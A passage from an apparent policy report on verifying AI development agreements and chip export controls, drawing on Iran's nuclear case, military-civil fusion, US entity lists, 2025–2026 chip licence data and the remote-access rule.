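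Developers also buy chips for customers they do not yet have. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A firm growing this fast has to order capacity well before it knows what demand will be, so its spending can far exceed its revenue without any hidden purpose. If the customers arrive late, the firm will have more capacity than its civilian business can use, as Japan has more plutonium than its reactors can use.

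Dividing a cluster's capacity by its number of chatbot users makes no sense if its owner uses it for something else, such as ranking advertisements. Many large clusters have no chatbot users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

These practices limit how much an unexplained remainder can prove. Suppose seven in ten innocent developers would show one as large as the hypothetical company's. Even if every prohibited programme did too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4. Nobody has measured the true share of innocent developers, but OpenAI's even split suggests it is high.

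A remainder that lasts for years is better evidence, especially when chips are scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. An owner with spare chips can earn money by renting them out, and SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A commercial firm that left tens of thousands of chips without declared work for two years would lose a lot of potential income and would have to explain why. The argument is weaker for a state laboratory, which may not want to rent out its chips, and it would not hold for any owner if the shortage became a glut.

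### Small remainders and strict limits

The test is far too coarse to detect violations of a low limit on training. The 65,000 spare chips could reach the draft superintelligence agreement's usual ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours. About 290 chips, or 0.3 percent of the site, could reach it in 100 days, and no estimate of users' needs is accurate to 0.3 percent. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to check, since breaking it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. The test also covers only known sites, so it would miss computing capacity at undeclared ones.

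Inspectors could do better with the operator's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work. Inspectors check the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would add sensors such as power meters to estimate the total computing done, so that inspectors could see whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

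A record of actual use is better than a guess about civilian need, but it still leaves a margin of error. At the hypothetical site, a 1 percent error would hide 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the draft's limit more than threefold in 100 days. Baker and colleagues also say that the sensor method has unsolved technical problems and would probably need separate trusted clusters for the analysis.

### Why computing has no enrichment level

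In Iran's case, inspectors could measure the uranium itself rather than rely on the size of the plant. Enrichment level is a physical property of the uranium, so inspectors can still measure it months later. It also distinguishes civilian use from weapons use fairly well, because power stations run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium.

Training a weapons model leaves no physical mark on the chips, and the finished model is easy to copy and hide and has no measurable property that reveals its purpose. The amount of computation does not distinguish civilian from prohibited uses either. Commercial developers carry out the largest known training runs, and fine-tuning a weapons model takes far less computation, so a smaller run could produce the more dangerous model.

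Engineers might be able to build hardware that can serve users but is poorly suited to training large models. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. At the hypothetical site's speed per chip, a single group would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the links, but would not have to see any code. The restriction would do little to enforce a ban on weapons models, because a single group can be enough to fine-tune one.

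### More work from the same remainder

Even a correct estimate soon goes out of date because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building and training models, reduces the computation needed for a given result. Scher and Thiergart consider it a core difficulty of verification, and the essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall AI progress to it.

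Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that after two years the hypothetical company has won so many customers that only 20,000 of its chips are spare. Those chips could do about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, less than a third of what the original 65,000 could do. But with methods nine times as efficient, they could achieve what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, nearly three times what the original 65,000 could have achieved then.

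Progress also changes the estimate of civilian need. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. An analyst who kept using the old figure for tokens per chip would overestimate the number of chips that users needed and underestimate the capacity left over, which would also have become more useful.

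## Weighing military funding, staff and customers

An analyst can learn more about who will use a programme's spare chips by checking whether the military funds the work, staffs it or receives the results. An estimate of the number of spare chips cannot show this. Military ties have been useful evidence in nuclear cases because armies have little ordinary reason to help generate electricity. In AI cases, a military customer is much weaker evidence of a prohibited purpose, since armies have many ordinary reasons to buy AI.

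### Iran's defence ministry and its centrifuges

In 2006 Mark Fitzpatrick, a nonproliferation specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that Iran intended to develop the ability to build a nuclear weapon. Its enrichment programme made little economic sense, and at least ten signs of military involvement had emerged.

Other accounts give examples of such involvement. Strofova (2006), in a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, noted that seven of the 13 workshops making centrifuge parts were on sites that Iran's defence ministry controlled. The ministry also built and first ran the Gchine uranium mine, according to Albright and Burkhard (2022) in *Gchine Coverup Part 3*. There was also a possible link to missiles. *Assessing Iran's Nuclear Programme*, which Fitzpatrick wrote for a British parliamentary committee, described a computer drive that an Iranian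 defector had handed over in 2004, containing plans for a missile nose cone that could carry a spherical object resembling a nuclear device.

These ties were informative because a civilian power programme does not need them. A power company sells electricity to homes and factories, and needs reactor engineers, a regulator, lenders and a fuel supplier. It may want soldiers to guard its site, but it has no obvious reason to let the defence ministry run its uranium mine. If, for illustration, defence ministries made centrifuge parts in 5 percent of peaceful enrichment programmes and 60 percent of weapons programmes, their involvement would have a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of a weapons programme.

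Even in the nuclear field, military ties can have innocent explanations. In a country with little other advanced industry, the defence ministry may own the best precision workshops. That could explain several of Iran's signs at once, so the ten signs were not ten independent pieces of evidence. Brazil's navy developed the country's centrifuges, and its safeguards agreement allows Brazil to use nuclear energy to propel submarines. Brazil once had a secret weapons programme, but the navy kept its role after that programme ended.

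Perhaps for such reasons, some nuclear checklists leave out military ties. The four tables of indicators in *Peaceful Uses Bona Fides*, a study from an American government laboratory (Ajemian, Hazel and colleagues, 2007), do not measure military involvement. Ajemian and colleagues gave most weight to activities that only a weapons programme would need, which they called a "smoking gun". By their criteria, Brazil met at least the minimum standard for peaceful use in every category.

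In Iran's case, the military signs correctly indicated work relevant to nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some activities continued later, but the work never went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

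Military ties supported the conclusion that Iran had worked towards a weapon, but they could not show whether it was still doing so. American intelligence agencies judged in December 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in 2003, three years before Fitzpatrick published the count of ten. A workshop on a defence ministry site would have looked much the same before and after the halt.

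A government can also remove a military tie once it knows inspectors are looking for it. Albright and Burkhard, using documents from Iran's nuclear archive, found that officials secretly transferred the Gchine mine from the defence ministry to the civilian atomic energy agency in 2003 and 2004. The Institute for Science and International Security, which published their work, reports that Iran considered several companies before choosing one to pose as the mine's official contractor. An inspector who checked only the ownership papers in 2005 would have taken the mine for a civilian one.

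### Military-civil fusion and two American lists

Safeguards give a state reason to keep civilian nuclear work apart from its army, whereas China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology in general, along with firms and researchers. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. The policy opens military contracts to private companies, supports joint laboratories and lets defence firms sell their inventions to civilian customers.

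The policy gives other governments a reason to worry about Chinese technology companies, but it also makes military ties less useful for telling those companies apart. If a government encourages every capable firm to work with the army, a firm may have a military contract simply because it is capable.

Section 1260H of the US defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify because the Chinese armed forces own or control it, because it acts for them, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. The last category includes companies that have a licence to make military equipment, are in a military-civil fusion zone, advertise on military procurement platforms, or are affiliated with China's industry ministry, even through a research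 project.

The Commerce Department's Entity List uses a different test. It now covers foreign parties that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy (BIS, 2024). BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction.

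| | Pentagon's Section 1260H list | Commerce Department's Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Does the company belong to, work for or contribute to China's military sector? | Has the party acted, or might it act, against American security or foreign policy? |
| **Who can appear** | Chinese companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States | Foreign companies, institutions and people |
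| **Main effect** | Limits the Pentagon's own purchases from the company | Exporters need a licence to supply it |

The Pentagon's list mainly records affiliation, while the Entity List is closer to a judgement about conduct or risk. Neither establishes that a company is building a particular weapon. A company can appear on the Pentagon's list and still lawfully receive American chips if Commerce approves the sale.

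A listing can also rest on weak evidence. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its place on an earlier Pentagon list of the same kind. The Pentagon had relied partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investment in 5G and AI, a description that could have fit many ordinary technology companies. A federal judge found the evidence inadequate and suspended the restrictions, and the Pentagon then removed Xiaomi from the list.

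### The chip licences of 2025 and 2026

Commerce's decisions on chip exports show that two parts of one government can treat a military tie very differently. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved customers in China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then set out case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, provided that sellers met certain security requirements.

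The results became public on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, including some for designated Chinese military companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가* gives the exact totals for December 2025 to May 2026 as 879,868 approved out of 3,444,160 requested, or 25.5 percent. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies that are now on the Pentagon's list.

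| Company | Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

The four designated military companies account for 31 percent of the approvals, but only Tencent, with 17 percent, was on the Pentagon's list when Commerce decided. The Pentagon added the other three after the approval period had ended. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on technology controls, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips had gone to designated military companies. He also questioned whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. His figure includes the 14 percent that went to companies not yet listed at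 the time.

An analyst who used the June 2026 list to judge a decision made in March would be assuming that the licensing officer had information that was not yet public. Still, the listing date does not settle what the officer should have known, because a company's military ties usually exist before the Pentagon publishes a finding about them, and Commerce could have asked the Pentagon what it knew. A fair review would need the evidence in each file on the day of approval as well as the listing date.

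McGuire also spoke of chips "sent" to China, but the percentage refers to chips that companies had permission to send. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, AsiaOne reported. Reuters' sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping the chip to China.

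Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quoted the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, as saying in January that under Commerce's rule "no chips would be approved if there is a military end user". The approvals do not necessarily break that rule, because a company can have military ties without being the military end user of a particular chip. Tencent, for example, could use a chip for its games and messaging while another part of the company sold cloud services to the army. Commerce has to judge where each shipment will go and who will use it, which the Pentagon's list does not show.

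The totals do not show how much weight Commerce gave to military ties. A better test would compare listed and unlisted companies that placed similar orders. If Commerce approved orders from both groups at the same rate, military ties probably made little difference to its decisions.

### The same test on American developers

A method for judging Chinese companies should also produce sensible results when a Chinese analyst applies it to American ones. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's contract covered prototypes for both combat and administrative work. An analyst in Beijing who listed every developer with a defence contract would include most of the leading American companies.

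Some personal ties are just as close. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, as part-time officers in its reserve. If a Chinese developer's head of product held a commission in the People's Liberation Army, many American analysts would treat it as strong evidence of a military purpose. The commission would be better evidence if such commissions were rare among comparable companies or if the officer directed weapons work.

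American forces also reportedly used a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The model reportedly ran in Maven, a Palantir system that helps them select targets. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school.

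Claude's reported use in Maven is good evidence that American forces used a commercial model in military operations, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic developed Claude for that purpose, since the company sells the model to a large civilian market. It also does not show whether anyone would have broken a ban on AI weapons, because Maven might be allowed under a ban on weapons that attack without human approval but prohibited under a ban on AI in target selection. If a developer's chief executive does not know how a customer used its model in a strike, an outsider will learn little about that use from the developer's list of customers.

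A military customer is a weak indicator of prohibited purpose once such customers are common. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 developers have a prohibited purpose, and military customers buy from 95 percent of those 40 and 90 percent of the rest.

| | Prohibited | Innocent | Share prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All developers** | 40 | 960 | 4.0% |
| **With military customers** | 38 | 864 | 4.2% |
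| **Without military customers** | 2 | 96 | 2.0% |

The likelihood ratio of a military customer is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so finding one raises the probability of a prohibited purpose only from 4.0 to 4.2 percent. The absence of military customers is more informative because it halves the probability, but armies keep many contracts secret, so an outsider may be unable to confirm it.

The ratio depends on how common military customers are among innocent developers. If only 10 percent of innocent developers had them, the ratio would be 9.5, and 28 percent of the developers with military customers would be prohibited. But the leading American companies have become more open to military work. OpenAI's rules forbade "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. A defence contract with either company would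 have been much more surprising in 2023 than in 2026, so an analyst who still used the 2023 ratio would overestimate how strong the evidence is.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded American AI research since the 1960s, including work not aimed at any particular weapon, so a grant for general research on computer vision is weak evidence of a weapons purpose. A grant is stronger evidence if it pays for a named weapon and makes further payments conditional on tests of that weapon.

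### Who supplies AI to the Chinese army

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these ties in China through published military contracts. Its report *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and identified 273 suppliers. Most suppliers were private companies rather than state-owned defence enterprises, and only 8 percent of all the suppliers were on American export control and sanctions lists.

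A larger CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winning organisations. It looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that reported no state ownership, and about two thirds of those had been founded since 2010. State-owned defence groups and research institutes still had a leading role.

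Both studies show that civilian companies supply AI to the Chinese army, but neither shows how many do. The three-quarters figure is the share of repeat suppliers that were civilian. A likelihood ratio requires the share of innocent civilian developers that supply the military, which could be small even if most repeat suppliers are civilian.

The likelihood ratio of 1.06 may be reasonable for a handful of large developers that every ministry wants to hire, but it would be too low for a small company in a sector where most companies had no military work. Suppose China had 5,000 AI developers and, as an extreme case, all 1,560 contract winners were among them and innocent. About 31 percent of innocent developers would then have won a contract. If 95 percent of developers with prohibited programmes had also won one, the ratio would be about 3.

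The contract data have other limits. They cover only notices that the army or its suppliers made public, so they probably miss much of the most sensitive work. Self-reported ownership can conceal informal state influence. A contract award does not prove that the supplier delivered a working system. "AI-related" covers products as different as translation software and drone control. The closer analysis also left out organisations with only one contract, which may include small companies with a single important product.

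Together, the two studies suggest that American lists can fail both by including a large consumer company with many innocent activities and by missing a small supplier whose main product is for the army. A company's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that it has no military work.

### Whether affiliation should be disqualifying

Some officials and analysts would refuse advanced chips to any company with ties to the Chinese military. They argue that a company's present intentions matter little because the state can change them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party can pressure a company without a court order. A company that now uses its chips for shopping recommendations might later have to give the army access to them.

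This is a serious argument about what the Chinese state could do, but it does not make affiliation a good indicator of purpose. If the state can compel any company, it can compel one with no military customers as well as one with hundreds. The argument therefore supports restricting sales to the whole country more than it supports refusing sales to listed companies. An official trying to preserve the American lead in computing capacity over Chinese firms does not need to know what any particular buyer intends. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares American policies at this national level and estimates that strict enforcement, combined with an end to H200 licences, would raise that lead in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold.

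An existing military tie could still matter because it makes a transfer faster. A company that already serves the army may have staff with security clearances, connections to military networks and software that military users understand. A company without these might need months to prepare. Affiliation is therefore evidence of how quickly a capability could move into military use, which is a separate question from whether anyone has planned the move.

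Critics of the broad approach object that it covers most of the sector. Tencent called its listing "clearly a mistake" and denied being a military company or supplier. Its denial is weak evidence, since a guilty company would issue one too, but the critics' wider objection is sound. The criteria for a military-civil fusion contributor cover companies that advertise to the army or take part in research with the industry ministry. A Chinese list with equivalent criteria would include most leading American developers. The Defense Production Act also allows an American president to require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other customers' orders.

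The two sides are partly answering different questions. A licensing officer who wants to keep chips away from the Chinese army may reasonably refuse a sale on weak evidence, especially if the seller has other buyers. An analyst who accuses a company of building a prohibited weapon needs evidence that distinguishes it from innocent ones, and affiliation alone will rarely provide that for a large AI developer.

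### Ties that discriminate better

More specific ties can do so. The table gives invented figures for a hypothetical ban on AI for one class of weapon. "Innocent" programmes include those that do permitted military work.

| Tie | Innocent programmes that have it | Prohibited programmes that have it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any military customer | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| Model delivered only to the military | 15% | 60% | 4 |
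| Dedicated unit for weapons work | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Military control of the work | 5% | 40% | 8 |

A dedicated unit is a group of staff who work on a military application and have little to do with the company's other products. Its existence shows that the company does more than sell the army a general product, but an analyst still has to find out what the unit does. OpenAI opened a division for government customers in 2025, and such a division may consist mainly of salespeople, lawyers and engineers who connect the standard model to government systems. A unit that employs missile guidance engineers and sends its results to a weapons test range would be much stronger evidence.

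Military control means that officers decide what the programme does. They may set its technical goals, choose its staff, approve its results or decide who can enter the building. Iran's defence ministry had this kind of control when it built and ran the Gchine mine. In an AI programme, a contract might let officers choose the training tasks and forbid the company to release the model without their permission. An army that only buys a subscription has no such powers. Control can be hard to see from outside, and the military may have it even when the documents name a civilian owner.

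Even military control can have an innocent explanation. An army may control a programme closely because the programme handles classified maps or plans the movement of fuel. With the invented figures and the earlier base rate of 4 percent, discovering military control would raise the probability of a prohibited purpose to 25 percent. Such control mainly distinguishes military programmes from civilian ones, so the analyst still has to determine whether the military work is banned or permitted.

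Exclusive delivery means that the military is the only customer for a model or a version of it. This needs an explanation, because a commercial developer usually wants to spread the high cost of training over many buyers. The reason is often secrecy. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models adapted to handle classified material and available only to American national security agencies. The agencies could use them for tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning, so exclusivity did not show that the models were for a banned weapon.

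An analyst can learn more from how much business the developer loses by offering the exclusive version. Anthropic kept selling its other models to the public, so it did not have to give up its civilian market to serve the agencies. A company that withdrew its best model from paying civilian customers and supplied it only to a missile command would lose revenue, and neither the need to protect classified data nor an ordinary government contract would explain that choice.

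## Reading purchases and buyers: red flags and catch-all export rules

A seller often sees things that an outside analyst cannot, such as a buyer's address, payment terms and answers to questions about the product. American export law requires sellers of sensitive goods to infer the buyer's purpose from such evidence, and prosecutors can charge a seller who ships an order after ignoring clear signs of a forbidden use.

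### The American procedure

The exporter first classifies the item by its number on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips come under 3A090. For these chips, the number and the destination usually determine whether the sale needs a licence. A sale to China needs one whatever the buyer intends. The exporter then screens the buyer, the shipping agent and any other known party against government lists such as the Entity List.

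Looking for red flags takes much more judgement than either of these steps. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, usually called the "Know Your Customer" guidance, describes red flags as abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be going to an inappropriate use, user or destination. Its 29 examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance or turning down routine installation, and a freight company listed as the final destination. In another example, a bridge or tunnel connects a customer's factory to a plant that makes advanced chips, and the seller must treat the two as one site unless BIS has issued an opinion clearing the customer.

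Exporters may take the customer's word and have no duty to investigate unless they see a red flag. If they see one, they must ask about the end use, the end user and the final country, then reconsider all the information together. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should refuse the order or send BIS the facts, normally as a licence application, and wait for its response.

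This procedure suits weak evidence. A red flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 can justify telephoning a customer, though not accusing them, and the customer's answers may be much better evidence than the red flag was.

### What the law means by knowledge

Catch-all clauses apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. BIS defines knowledge more broadly than in ordinary speech, to include near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. "Reason to know" is a variant of the same term. Officials can infer awareness if an exporter consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts (wilful blindness).

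Suppose a buyer's email mentions "our client in Shenzhen", and a sales manager deletes it and tells staff to stop asking customers where goods are going. The manager has not avoided knowledge in the legal sense. Under the guidance, this is "self-blinding", which officials would usually treat as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the whole company's knowledge, so a firm cannot protect itself by stopping its salespeople from talking to its lawyers.

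The law does not specify how high a "high probability" must be. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known, but the definition still uses "high probability".

### The military end-use rule

The main military catch-all clause is BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It covers every item under American export jurisdiction for Russia and Belarus, but only items on a separate list for China and four other countries. A companion rule, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers any item intended for Chinese military intelligence.

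A "military end use" includes building an item into a weapon and anything that supports or contributes to the operation, maintenance, repair, development or production of military equipment. A "military end user" may be an army, a national police force, an intelligence organisation, or any company whose work is intended to support military end uses. BIS publishes a list of such users, but it is not exhaustive for customers in the countries concerned, so an exporter selling to an unlisted company in China must judge whether that company is a military end user. For a Chinese military end user in a third country, the exporter can rely on the list.

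BIS reviews applications for China under this rule with a presumption of denial. But the rule doesn't help determine whether a programme is building a banned weapon, because an army is a military end user whether it buys a listed computer to run its payroll or to guide missiles. The exporter has to establish only that the customer is military, which is far easier than establishing what military work it does.

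### Red flags for AI chips

In May 2025 BIS added red flags for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, based on smuggling schemes that officials had already found. The table lists all 11. The right-hand column, which is not part of the guidance, gives an assessment of who else would show each flag.

| Red flag | Innocent customers who may show it |
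|---|---|
| Received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Any company founded since then |
| Received some before October 2022 and significantly more afterwards | Almost any growing AI company |
| Gives only a home address for an order too big for personal use | Very small start-ups |
| Has little or no online presence, or English and foreign-language websites that differ suspiciously | New firms, firms with a few private clients |
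| Has an unknown installation address, or an unclear headquarters or parent company | Distributors buying for stock |
| Names a recipient in an unrelated business, such as a bank or mail centre | Firms that use agents to receive goods |
| Shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a government list | Tenants of large office buildings |
| Names an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Newly registered subsidiaries |
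| Has an address in a country for which the chips need a licence | Every honest buyer in that country |
| Names a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space | Sites still under construction |
| Rents out computing and cannot confirm that no user has its headquarters in China | Cloud companies with many small customers |

Together, the first two red flags cover nearly every large buyer. A smuggling company set up to evade the controls would have made no purchases before they began in October 2022. But ChatGPT was released the following month, and most honest firms that now buy AI chips in quantity also bought none, or far fewer, before the controls. Only established customers whose purchases have barely grown avoid both red flags, so the likelihood ratio of each must be close to 1.

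The red flag about power and cooling is much better. An honest buyer of several thousand chips should have arranged a site with enough electricity to run them, whereas a smuggler's declared site may exist only on paper. A seller can also check the buyer's answer with the data centre or the electricity company.

The guidance also recommends checks for new customers, especially those outside a group of close American partners. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, obtain a signed statement of the end use, and get written confirmation from the data centre that the user may operate there. BIS also recommends a visit or an independent auditor. A data centre able to run more than 10 megawatts of such servers deserves extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts would run about 7,700 H100-equivalents at the power use of the hypothetical site described earlier.

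### An order from a new reseller

Suppose an American server maker receives an order for 4,000 H100s from a reseller founded in 2025. The reseller is in a country to which such chips can normally be exported without a licence. It has no data centre of its own and describes the end user as "a regional AI company".

The product's classification does not require a licence for this destination, and the reseller's name is not on any screening list. The clean screening result is only slightly reassuring, because a company founded in 2025 has had little time to be listed.

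The order shows four red flags. The reseller bought no chips before October 2022, it has given no installation address, and nobody knows who owns the end user. The fourth, from the older guidance, is that a distributor is ordering equipment that the supplier normally customises or installs for the user. These flags are not independent evidence, because any new reseller that wants to keep its client's name from a supplier, perhaps because the supplier might approach the client directly, will show all four.

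The seller now has to inquire. It asks for the user's name and parent company, the address where the chips will run, and written confirmation from the data centre. The chips would need about 5 megawatts, so the seller also asks for a lease or power contract for that capacity.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 orders like this are diversions, that 81 of the 90 honest resellers can produce these documents, and that 2 of the 10 smugglers can forge them. Of the 83 resellers who pass, 2 are smugglers, or 2.4 percent. Of the 17 who fail, 8 are smugglers, or 47 percent. The inquiry separates the orders far better than the red flags, which were present in all 100.

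An exporter would be unwise to ship to a reseller who failed. A 47 percent risk may not amount to a "high probability", but BIS warns that anyone who proceeds despite an unexplained red flag risks being found to have had "knowledge". The exporter can refuse the order, or apply for a licence and let the government decide. However, nine of the 17 resellers who failed are honest, and some of them will lose a sale because their client would not sign a form.

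Even a complete set of documents would establish only where the chips are going. If the named user is a real company in a real data centre, the seller still has little idea what the company will train.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a data centre's location mattered more than who used it. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore usually rent one in another country. Under the May 2025 guidance, a licence might be needed if somebody knew that a model trained on such chips would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

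BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, drops that condition. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies whatever those companies use the computing for.

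The rule requires checks at several points in the supply chain. Chip exporters must check the data centres they supply, and data centres must check their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. If a data centre that began with only Japanese customers later rents significant capacity to a Chinese one, its operator then needs a licence. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, must check the designers. They must also presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are meant for data centres, and the new rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise.

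Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical site, 760 H100s would take about four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A company could therefore do a serious training run while staying below the threshold. The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might also try to rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train a single model across them, though.

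Here, a customer's headquarters and ownership serve as a proxy for intent. BIS fears that rented chips could help a rival develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation, but a data centre needs a licence even if it finds no sign of these uses. The proxy is practical because a data centre can look up a customer's parent company in a corporate register but has no similar record of what a model is for. However, the test does not distinguish between a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese missile laboratory. It would also miss a foreign company with no Chinese owner that trains models for the Chinese army under contract, unless the data centre discovered the arrangement. Purpose may matter again when a company applies for a licence, because BIS reviews applications case by case.

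The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because BIS considers them less of a threat. This exemption makes the rule depend on the customer's purpose again. A Chinese video company could truthfully say that it rents 5,000 chips for recommendations, then train a language model on them when traffic is low. The data centre's operator would have to notice the change in workload, because the hardware would look the same.

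A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue.

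The change affects how an analyst should read older evidence. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia in 2024 was usually using a lawful route that BIS had left open, so the rental is poor evidence that the company was hiding anything. If the same company secretly rented 5,000 chips in 2027, it would be breaking a rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements, so this distinction may be disputed.

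BIS has been slower to make every exporter trace ownership. Under the last of its 29 general red flags, an exporter who knows that a customer has owners on certain government lists would have to work out how much of the customer those owners hold. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones this requirement until 10 January 2027.

### Europe and China

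Exporters have to infer less under Article 4 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. It covers unlisted items that may be used for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or missiles that could carry them, for military purposes in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority has told it of such a use. If the exporter is itself "aware" of one, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

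Article 4 itself imposes no duty on an exporter who merely suspects a forbidden use, but a member state may require a licence by law when the exporter has grounds for suspecting one. The same doubtful order could therefore need a licence in one European country and not in another. The European approach protects poorly informed exporters better than the American one does, but it depends more on the authorities learning about a suspicious sale before it happens.

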